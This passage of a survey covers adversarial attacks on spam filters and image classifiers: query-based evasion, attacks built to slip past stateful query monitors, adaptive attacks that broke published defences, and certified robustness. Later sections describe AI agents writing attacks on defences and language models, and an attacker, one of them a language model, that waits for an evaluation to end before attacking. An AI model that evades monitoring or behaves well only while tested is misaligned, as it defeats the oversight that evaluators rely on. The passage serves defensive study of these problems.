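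When the attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. More than half the results were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 common words reduced the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16% and 28% of runs, respectively, that never found a usable starting point.

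Disguising one message can take many queries, but a spammer can reuse what they reveal. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for words that make any message seem more legitimate. The attacker finds a message that the filter barely blocks, adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and notes which ones get it through. Adding 30 of the best words got half of the previously blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested. An attacker who made no queries could choose words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam, but needed up to 150 of them for the same result. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

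Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, partly because users had labelled messages inconsistently. In a brief test with that rate at 5%, the filters were easier to fool. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary experiments.

### Progress on the open questions

No later proof seems to have closed the gap between L + √L·D and the lower bound of about L + D. Nelson and colleagues also asked whether a polynomial method could work without randomness when the passing region is convex, which appears to be open too.

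Some non-convex filters are impossible to search efficiently. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two messages, one closer than the other to what the spammer wants to send. A spammer who knows only the worse message has to guess the better one from exponentially many possibilities. It is still unclear which non-convex filters have enough structure to help an attacker.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argue that, for practical purposes, an attacker can efficiently copy any filter that a defender can efficiently learn. The attacker collects messages with the filter's verdicts and trains a model of the same kind on them. Because the filter itself fits those verdicts perfectly, a learning method good enough for the defender will also bring the attacker's copy as close to the filter as desired. In their experiments on Enron email,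 the attack worked against both learning methods tested, and worked better against the more accurate one.

"Close" means that the copy agrees with the filter on most messages drawn from the usual distribution. A spammer needs the copy to be right about a few unusual messages near the boundary, where it may be wrong even if it is 99.9% accurate overall. The theorem suggests that reverse engineering is easy in practice, but it does not guarantee that a spammer can find a near-minimal evasion.

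Richer feedback can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. If a linear filter returns its score, D + 1 queries are enough to recover every weight and the threshold exactly. The three-word example takes four queries, one with an empty message and one for each word. More complicated models have no such simple formula, and defenders are still trying to limit what attackers can learn from scores. *Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, proposes an add-on defence for services that return scores, meant to work against attackers who adapt to it.

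### Filters that answer partly at random

A filter might be harder to evade if it gave different answers at different times. The attacker would learn less from each query and would have to weigh the drawbacks of a change against the chance that it fails. Nelson and colleagues did not know whether this provably increases the number of queries needed.

Vorobeychik and Li analysed a defender who trains two filters and picks one at random for each message. If the filters disagree on 6% of messages and each is equally likely to be picked, the attacker's best copy disagrees with the defender 3% of the time. But two filters that are each wrong about only 1% of messages can disagree on at most 2%, so the copy would disagree with the defender at most 1% of the time. Randomising therefore works well only if at least one filter is fairly inaccurate. In their experiments, the two filters became more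 alike with more training data, and randomising helped less.

Vorobeychik and Li also found that the defender should usually choose between the two filters with equal probability against targeted attacks, and always use the better filter against indiscriminate ones. They had expected the best odds to shift gradually towards the better filter. They present their analysis as an answer to the open question, but it concerns copying a randomised filter and gives no minimum number of queries for evading one.

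Experiments with randomized classifiers have given mixed results. In a test on 2,000 emails, *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) compared a fixed filter with a pair of filters that used different features and alternated at random. Under attack, the fixed filter was 66.1% accurate and the pair was 86.8% accurate. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reports that adding random noise to a classifier's weights reduced the success rate of evasion only from 80% to 65% on some data sets. The classifier had to stay accurate to be useful, so most of its answers were still good training labels for the attacker.

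Some apparent gains may also come from weak testing. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) warns that an attack algorithm can miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes a randomised set of models look more robust than it is.

### Attacks that see only the decision

Most later work on query attacks has used image classifiers. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that these attacks mostly follow the same plan. The attacker picks a direction, uses a binary search to find the boundary where the label changes, and adjusts the direction to bring that boundary point closer to the original image. HopSkipJump chooses the adjustment by testing many random points near the boundary. RayS adds or subtracts the same amount at every pixel, flips the sign for one rectangular block at a time, and keeps the flip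 if the boundary gets closer.

The earliest of these methods, Boundary Attack, originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues compared it with its successors on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a distance of 10 in the ℓ2 norm or 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm from the original image. A query is flagged if the classifier still assigns it to the class the attacker wants to escape.

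| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At the usual input size, a ResNet-50 image has about 150,000 numbers, so 328 queries is far fewer than one per feature. This does not contradict the lower bound of D queries, because RayS only has to find a small enough change, not one provably close to the smallest.

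Nelson and colleagues asked what an attacker can achieve with a fixed number of queries, and newer work builds that limit into the problem. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker must make the classifier give a chosen wrong label within a set distance and number of queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses fewer queries early in the attack by not estimating the shape of the boundary while the image is still far from the target. Both algorithms were tested on particular classifiers, and the results don't establish the best an attacker could do with a given number of queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) offers theory, but it looks for the nearest boundary point within a discrete set of directions, which is a narrower problem than the one Nelson and colleagues left open.

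### Defences that keep a record of queries

Nelson pointed out that the line searches are easy to detect because their queries are close to the message the spammer wants to send. Lowd and Meek's earlier method is harder to detect because it does not use that message until the end. Like the line searches, most attacks on image classifiers send long runs of similar inputs.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes that a service keep a history of queries and look for runs of similar ones. A typical detector measures the average distance between a new query and the most similar ones on record, and raises an alarm if that distance is too small. The paper also introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade this defence.

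Later versions, including Blacklight and PIHA, stopped nearly all the standard attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) then introduced an attack designed to evade them. The attack first sends queries to infer how the defence works, such as how similar two inputs can be before the service rejects one. It then chooses queries that stay under that limit but still bring it closer to evading the model. On several data sets, this raised the attack success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% within a reasonable number of queries.

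If the filter openly rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. The false answers that Nelson suggested could hide this.

Making the detector stricter risks flagging legitimate users, because they send similar inputs too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences and analyses how the trade-off with false positives affects an attack's progress. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a detector that faced this problem in a malware evasion contest. The detector stored only files that it had classified as malware. Storing harmless files as well might have exposed more probing, but it could also have raised an alarm whenever someone resubmitted a harmless file.

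### What a service can log and limit

A service can link queries most easily when they come from one account. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) acknowledges that an attacker who changes accounts breaks this link. Comparing queries across all accounts would avoid the problem, but it would also give the detector many more chances to flag innocent queries that happen to match.

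Limiting the number of queries can still make an attack harder. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) considers an attacker who wants to get a malicious file past an email server that restricts access to its detector. The attacker can alter the file freely and check offline that it still works, which takes about 45 seconds each time, so the main constraint is the number of queries to the detector.

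Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the number of queries the service flags matters most. Facebook, for example, lets users upload 1,000 images to an album at once, so an attacker can easily make many harmless uploads. If the service flags an upload as prohibited, however, it may slow down or close the account. The attacker can buy more accounts, but that costs money.

They therefore redesigned the attacks so that fewer queries are flagged, even though this takes more queries overall. Suppose an attacker wants to locate the boundary to one part in 1,000. A binary search takes ten queries, of which the service flags about five. The attacker can instead start on the passing side and move towards the original image in tiny steps, which may take 1,000 queries but triggers only one flag. Intermediate strategies trigger a few more flags but take far fewer queries.

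The redesigned version of RayS triggered 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flags than the original and sent 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. It also evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flags. If a service closed an account after every ten flags, an attack with the 244 flagged queries in the table would use up about 25 accounts, and the redesigned attack would use up about 10 to 12.

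Attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm gained much less. The most discreet one reduced flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. That is worthwhile only if one flag is about as bad for the attacker as 1,000 unflagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues leave open how to design attacks that work better when flagged and unflagged queries are weighted realistically.

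## Thirteen published defences that failed when retested

Researchers who propose a defence against adversarial examples usually claim that it resists white-box attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested thirteen such defences from leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition, and found attacks that got past each one.

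In earlier retests, Carlini and Wagner broke ten defences in 2017 and, with Athalye, seven more from a 2018 conference. In 2017, almost no designers had tried an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence. About a third had done so in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. According to Carlini's 2020 blog post about the study, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, only three of the thirteen papers lacked such an attack. Carlini had expected to find clear progress, but the defences were failing in basically the same way as before. Often they just made it harder for an attack to search for adversarial examples. Carlini was most worried that the papers explicitly denied doing this.

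### How a gradient attack works

Most of the thirteen defences were tested on CIFAR-10, where the usual perturbation budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This means the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 colour values, which range from 0 to 255, by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.

The attacker measures progress with a loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less sure of the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, and 2.3 when it is 10%. The gradient of the loss shows how it responds to a slight change in each colour value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

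x_{t+1} = Proj(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)))

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and α is the step size. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and the step size is 2. If raising the value increases the loss, the attack moves it to 102, then 104, and so on up to 108. "Proj" returns any value beyond the budget to the nearest permitted one, so the next step leaves it at 108. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back to 106. All 3,072 values move at once, and the attack succeeds if the model then gives a wrong answer.

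### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient towards higher loss, so a defence that makes the gradient useless will stop PGD even if adversarial examples are as common as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple case in which an undefended network's output scores are rounded very finely. A tiny change to the image then almost never changes the rounded scores, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. But the boundaries between classes have barely moved. An attacker can compare scores at points further apart, or remove the rounding step and attack the original network.

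An evaluator can often spot masking in a paper's published results. Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, and an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. An attacker who can use the gradient should normally do at least as well as one who sees only the model's outputs. An adaptive attack should do much better than one that ignores the defence. When the results break one of these patterns, the attack is probably failing for a reason other than robustness.

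### Fitting an attack to a defence

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the source code, guessed why the original tests might have missed a weakness, and tried the simplest attack that would exploit it. They needed no new techniques. If part of a defence has no useful gradient, an attacker can run that part normally but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method called BPDA. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

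The attack's choice of loss function often mattered most. One defence trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the predicted class's detector gives it a low score. Its designers' own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was most confident. Raising that score did not help if the classifier had predicted a different class. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, made the classifier predict it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, although they had initially expected the defence to survive.

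### Two defences in detail

The first, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs (one in ten in the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, and the gradient there gives no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

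The designers reported that this defence had 50.0% robust accuracy with adversarial training and 13.1% without it. They ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Their black-box test used adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which often fail to transfer to the original network.

Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of ordinary PGD. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 steps, or about 2 million gradients per image, robust accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without it. The same type of network has a robust accuracy of more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence removed almost all of that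 robustness.

The second defence uses error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so the receiver can repair mistakes. It gives each class a string of bits and trains a separate network to predict each bit. The classifier then chooses the class whose string is closest to the predictions. If the strings for "cat" and "dog" differ in eight places, an attacker must flip more than four of those bits to make the classifier mistake a cat for a dog. The designers hoped the networks would differ enough that an attack on one would not affect the others.

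The designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure cannot be right. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. If there are ten equally common classes, no classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy. The designers had taken the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

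Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the code. Each network's score passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then through a series of logarithms and exponentials. Ordinary computer arithmetic is too imprecise for these steps. For example, a sigmoid turns a score of 20 into 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero.

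The attackers removed the sigmoid and the logarithm that followed it from the version they attacked, and switched to a loss that handles extreme scores better. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started five times from different random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way. This brought accuracy below 5%.

The table gives robust accuracy for six of the thirteen defences. The budget is 8/255 or 0.031 except for Ensemble Diversity, where it is 0.01.

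| Defence | Main idea | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Predict a string of bits for each class | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Train several models to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | Blend the image with others and average the answers | About 57% | 43.9% |
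| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 50% | 32% |
| Class detectors, used as the classifier | Train one detector per class on attacked images | 55% | 37% |

Breaking Ensemble Diversity took almost no ingenuity. The original evaluation ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack made the classifier mislabel the remaining images.

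The last three defences kept considerable robustness, but apparently because of adversarial training. The network behind Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without blending, so the blending added almost nothing. ME-Net and the class detectors did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks each training image and teaches the model to classify the result correctly. In symbols, it looks for

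min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss on image x. The defender chooses the parameters θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so defenders approximate it with PGD, often using ten steps per image.

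Adversarial training has held up much better than other defences, probably because it adds no component that an attacker could remove or work around. The finished model is an ordinary network with different parameters, and projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks run on it as intended. The 2018 model from Mądry's group that established the method still has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

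Adversarial training needs a strong attack, however, because the model can't learn from adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. This probably explains why ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, cites research showing that even TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

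### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Papers' results are not comparable if every designer chooses the attacks and their settings. In 2020, Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches and uses only the model's scores, so gradient masking does not affect it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that the attacks have converged, and the variety of its attacks. Talluri recounts that when Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

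RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. It excludes defences that randomise their outputs or run an optimisation for each input, because these often only make gradient attacks harder. Its maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, to stop designers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack.

Three leaderboard entries each add a component to an adversarially trained model that is also on the leaderboard. One, MeanSparse, removes small variations in the signals inside the network. Another, the Neural ODE entry, adds a block designed to pull disturbed inputs back to a stable point.

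| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the model was less robust with it than without it under an adapted attack. For the Neural ODE entry, the evaluators only had to transfer adversarial examples made on the original model.

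Researchers still cite the higher numbers. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model based on its score of 75.28%.

### The best result and its cost

The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 as of 2026 is 73.71% accuracy under attack, by a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists it first. The model misclassifies about six of every 100 test images before any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 20.

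Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's small training set. Each training step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, because the program first had to attack the images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in total.

The model also classifies only 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes more than twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel found similar gaps across the leaderboard, where the ten most robust models averaged 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary model. All 98 robust models averaged 12.0 points below it, and 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Papers on robustness rarely report this comparison, so readers can't easily tell how much a defence reduces accuracy.

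To find out whether more computing power would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on synthetic data sets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted the loss under attack to the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E is left. With perfect synthetic data, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as 10²¹, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. But it does suggest that scale alone will not close the gap.

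### Why a failed attack proves so little

Anyone can check the image that a successful attack produces, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one loss and a certain number of steps, found no such image. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real figure, which may be far lower.

Testing more images doesn't correct the error caused by a weak attack. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, chance makes a result of 50% uncertain by only about one percentage point. A weak attack made the original result for k-Winners-Take-All wrong by almost 50 points.

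An evaluator can still gather indirect evidence. Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce the class detectors' accuracy to zero, but they thought their result was close to the true figure. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and their attack was simple too. Doubling the attack's steps and restarting it ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. They acknowledged that such an evaluation is always empirical; only a certificate can rule out every attack within the budget.

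Authors also have little reason to look for the strongest attack against their own defences. Carlini points out that someone who works on a defence for six months and then breaks it has a negative result that conferences won't accept. Each main conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. Carlini also thought reviewers pushed authors to claim robustness under every threat model. He wanted conferences to accept more papers with narrower claims.

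Defences have continued to fail when retested. Talluri describes a 2025 retest of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up each input. Earlier evaluators had computed the defence's gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes. When researchers corrected both errors, its robustness collapsed. Another attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Automating the attacker

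Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This argument applies well to fixed programs such as AutoAttack, but less well to an AI agent that can read a paper, study the code and write a new attack.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. An agent receives a paper and an implementation of its defence, and must produce adversarial images. Scoring is simple because a program only has to measure the defence's accuracy on those images. Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, in which published defences are rewritten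 to be easy to analyse.

The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. The exercises also did little to show which model was better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of them and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but they broke 13% and 30% of the real implementations.

Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. However, giving early agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their results, so their main difficulty was probably making an attack work in unfamiliar research code. Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models, which are much better at programming, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents also devised new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

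Stronger automatic attackers would make weak evaluations less common. They would also be available to real attackers, and their failures would still prove nothing.

### Attackers who wait for the test to end

All these evaluations assume that the tester plays the attacker, but a real attacker may already have access to the system during testing. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (October 2026), Singh analyses an attacker who waits until the system has passed its tests before attacking. Singh compares this to the devices that made some cars run cleanly only during emissions tests.

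Suppose the evaluator approves a system permanently after a series of trials, and the attacker can see when this happens. Until then, the system behaves exactly as if nobody were attacking it, so no statistical test can tell the difference. Let p be the normal failure rate, v the failure rate under attack, and H the number of tasks after approval. If the evaluator approves an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, the attacker can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

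H(v − p)(1 − γ)

For example, if a system normally fails on 1% of tasks but fails on 50% under attack, and the evaluator approves honest systems 95% of the time, the attacker can expect to cause at least 466 extra failures in the next 1,000 tasks. A stricter test doesn't lower this number unless it also rejects more honest systems.

Stricter tests also require many trials. In one of Singh's robot simulations, ruling out a rise of one percentage point above a failure rate of 45% would take about 23,000 trials, and the evaluator had 40. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple that number. Even with enough trials, the result would apply only to the system's behaviour during the test.

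Singh also tried the strategy on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. After approval, the attacker caused an average of 1.98 extra security violations per four tasks. In another experiment, a language-model attacker received only unreliable hints about whether the test was over. It still worked out when approval had probably happened and concentrated its attacks after that point.

The limit no longer applies if the evaluator keeps watching and can withdraw approval. For one such monitor, Singh proves that failures above a chosen reference rate grow roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks would allow about ten times as many extra failures. Against an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and its current reading, monitoring cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks. The system also completed fewer tasks, because withdrawing approval stops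 useful work too.

### Is the 8/255 budget a toy problem?

Few real attackers would limit themselves to changing each colour value by at most 8. Someone trying to get a prohibited image past a filter can crop it, rotate it or cover part of it. A defence that resists one kind of change may not resist others. Talluri reports a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

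A change that stays within the budget is also not always harmless. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. If a picture of a horse now looks like something else, a model that labels it differently isn't really making a mistake. By this estimate, even people would score only about 90%, so defences shouldn't aim for a perfect score.

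But these flaws explain only part of the failure. After a decade of work on tiny images, with a precise limit on how much an attacker can change them and a score that any computer can check, the best model is still more than 16 points below the human estimate. Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models is in a worse position, because its problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Twelve language-model defences have since failed when retested too.

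Failing the benchmark is more informative than passing it. An attacker who can make larger changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails at 8/255 will also fail against anyone with more freedom. But a model that passes may still fail against a rotated image, and we can infer almost nothing from its score about spam or malware detection.

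## Randomized smoothing and what a proof of robustness covers

A certificate rules out every harmful change within the budget, which a failed attack does not do. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Randomized smoothing is the leading way to certify large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) improved on two earlier, looser guarantees for it. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design.

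### How smoothing produces a certificate

Smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one that labels inputs by majority vote. To classify a photograph, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

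If the vote is lopsided, a small change to the photograph can't overturn it. Let p_A be the top class's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for any change whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

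The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the photograph, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation σ is 0.5. If the attacker moves the photograph a distance d towards the boundary, the noisy copies move with it, and the correct share falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. After a move of 0.3, the correct class still has 75% of the vote, and its share drops to 50% only at 0.64. Any other classifier with the same original vote would give the correct class at least as large a share after the same move.

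Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a neural network, so the method estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If 90,000 copies vote for the winning class, the bound is about 89.7% and the radius is 0.63. If all 100,000 do, the radius is still limited to 1.9, because the sample could have missed a small share of votes for other classes. With 10,000 copies, the maximum radius would be 1.6.

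Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and used 100 noisy copies of the photograph, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker could try to cause abstentions deliberately. The base classifier also has to learn from noisy images. More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture.

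An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers only a small change to each value if the attacker changes the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm is that amount times 388, the square root of 150,528. The certificate therefore covers a change of only about 0.4/255 per value, roughly a twentieth of the usual 8/255 budget. It covers much larger changes if they are limited to a few pixels. A radius of 1, for example, would cover changing 100 pixel values by 25 each on the 255-point scale.

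### Verifying the network directly

Other methods analyse the network's calculations. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the claim.

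This is the simplest form of bound propagation, which passes ranges of possible values from layer to layer. It ignores that both units depend on the same x and so can't both reach 1 at once. A better version bounds each unit by a straight line in x. Within this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the two bounds are added, so the output is at most 1.

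In a deep network, even straight-line bounds can become too loose. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit switched on and one with it switched off, and find bounds for each. This technique, called branch and bound, can eventually give an exact answer, either a proof or an adversarial example. But each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided units could lead to about 10¹⁵ cases.

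Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units, and had reached that size only with training that limited what the networks could learn. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current tools. The winner among 13 entries, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method.

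The competition's tasks include vision transformers and the image network VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters. Entrants don't necessarily solve the tasks they enter. A task's difficulty depends on the size of the budget and how the network was trained, as well as on the number of parameters. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes most formal verification methods as limited to models much smaller than those in practical use.

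Rounding creates another gap, because many verifiers' proofs apply to exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds every result. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that were slightly outside the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. The 2026 rules require each counterexample to be checked on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs extremely close to a boundary may still produce a different result on another system.

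A third approach is to build a network whose output changes only slowly as its input changes. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. If a two-class model has a score of 0.8, a decision boundary at zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1, an attacker must change the input by at least 0.8 to change the predicted class. Multiplying upper bounds on each layer's constant gives an upper bound for the whole network. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which may be far above the network's actual constant.

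*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem with orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect a vector but never change its length, so each layer has a limit of 1. Its networks have up to 2 billion parameters. Unlike smoothing, the method needs no noisy copies, and its certificates don't carry a small chance of error.

### Current certified accuracy

The table compares LipNeXt's best results with those of the original smoothing method. All radii are ℓ2 distances between images whose colour values range from 0 to 1.

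| Method | Images | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
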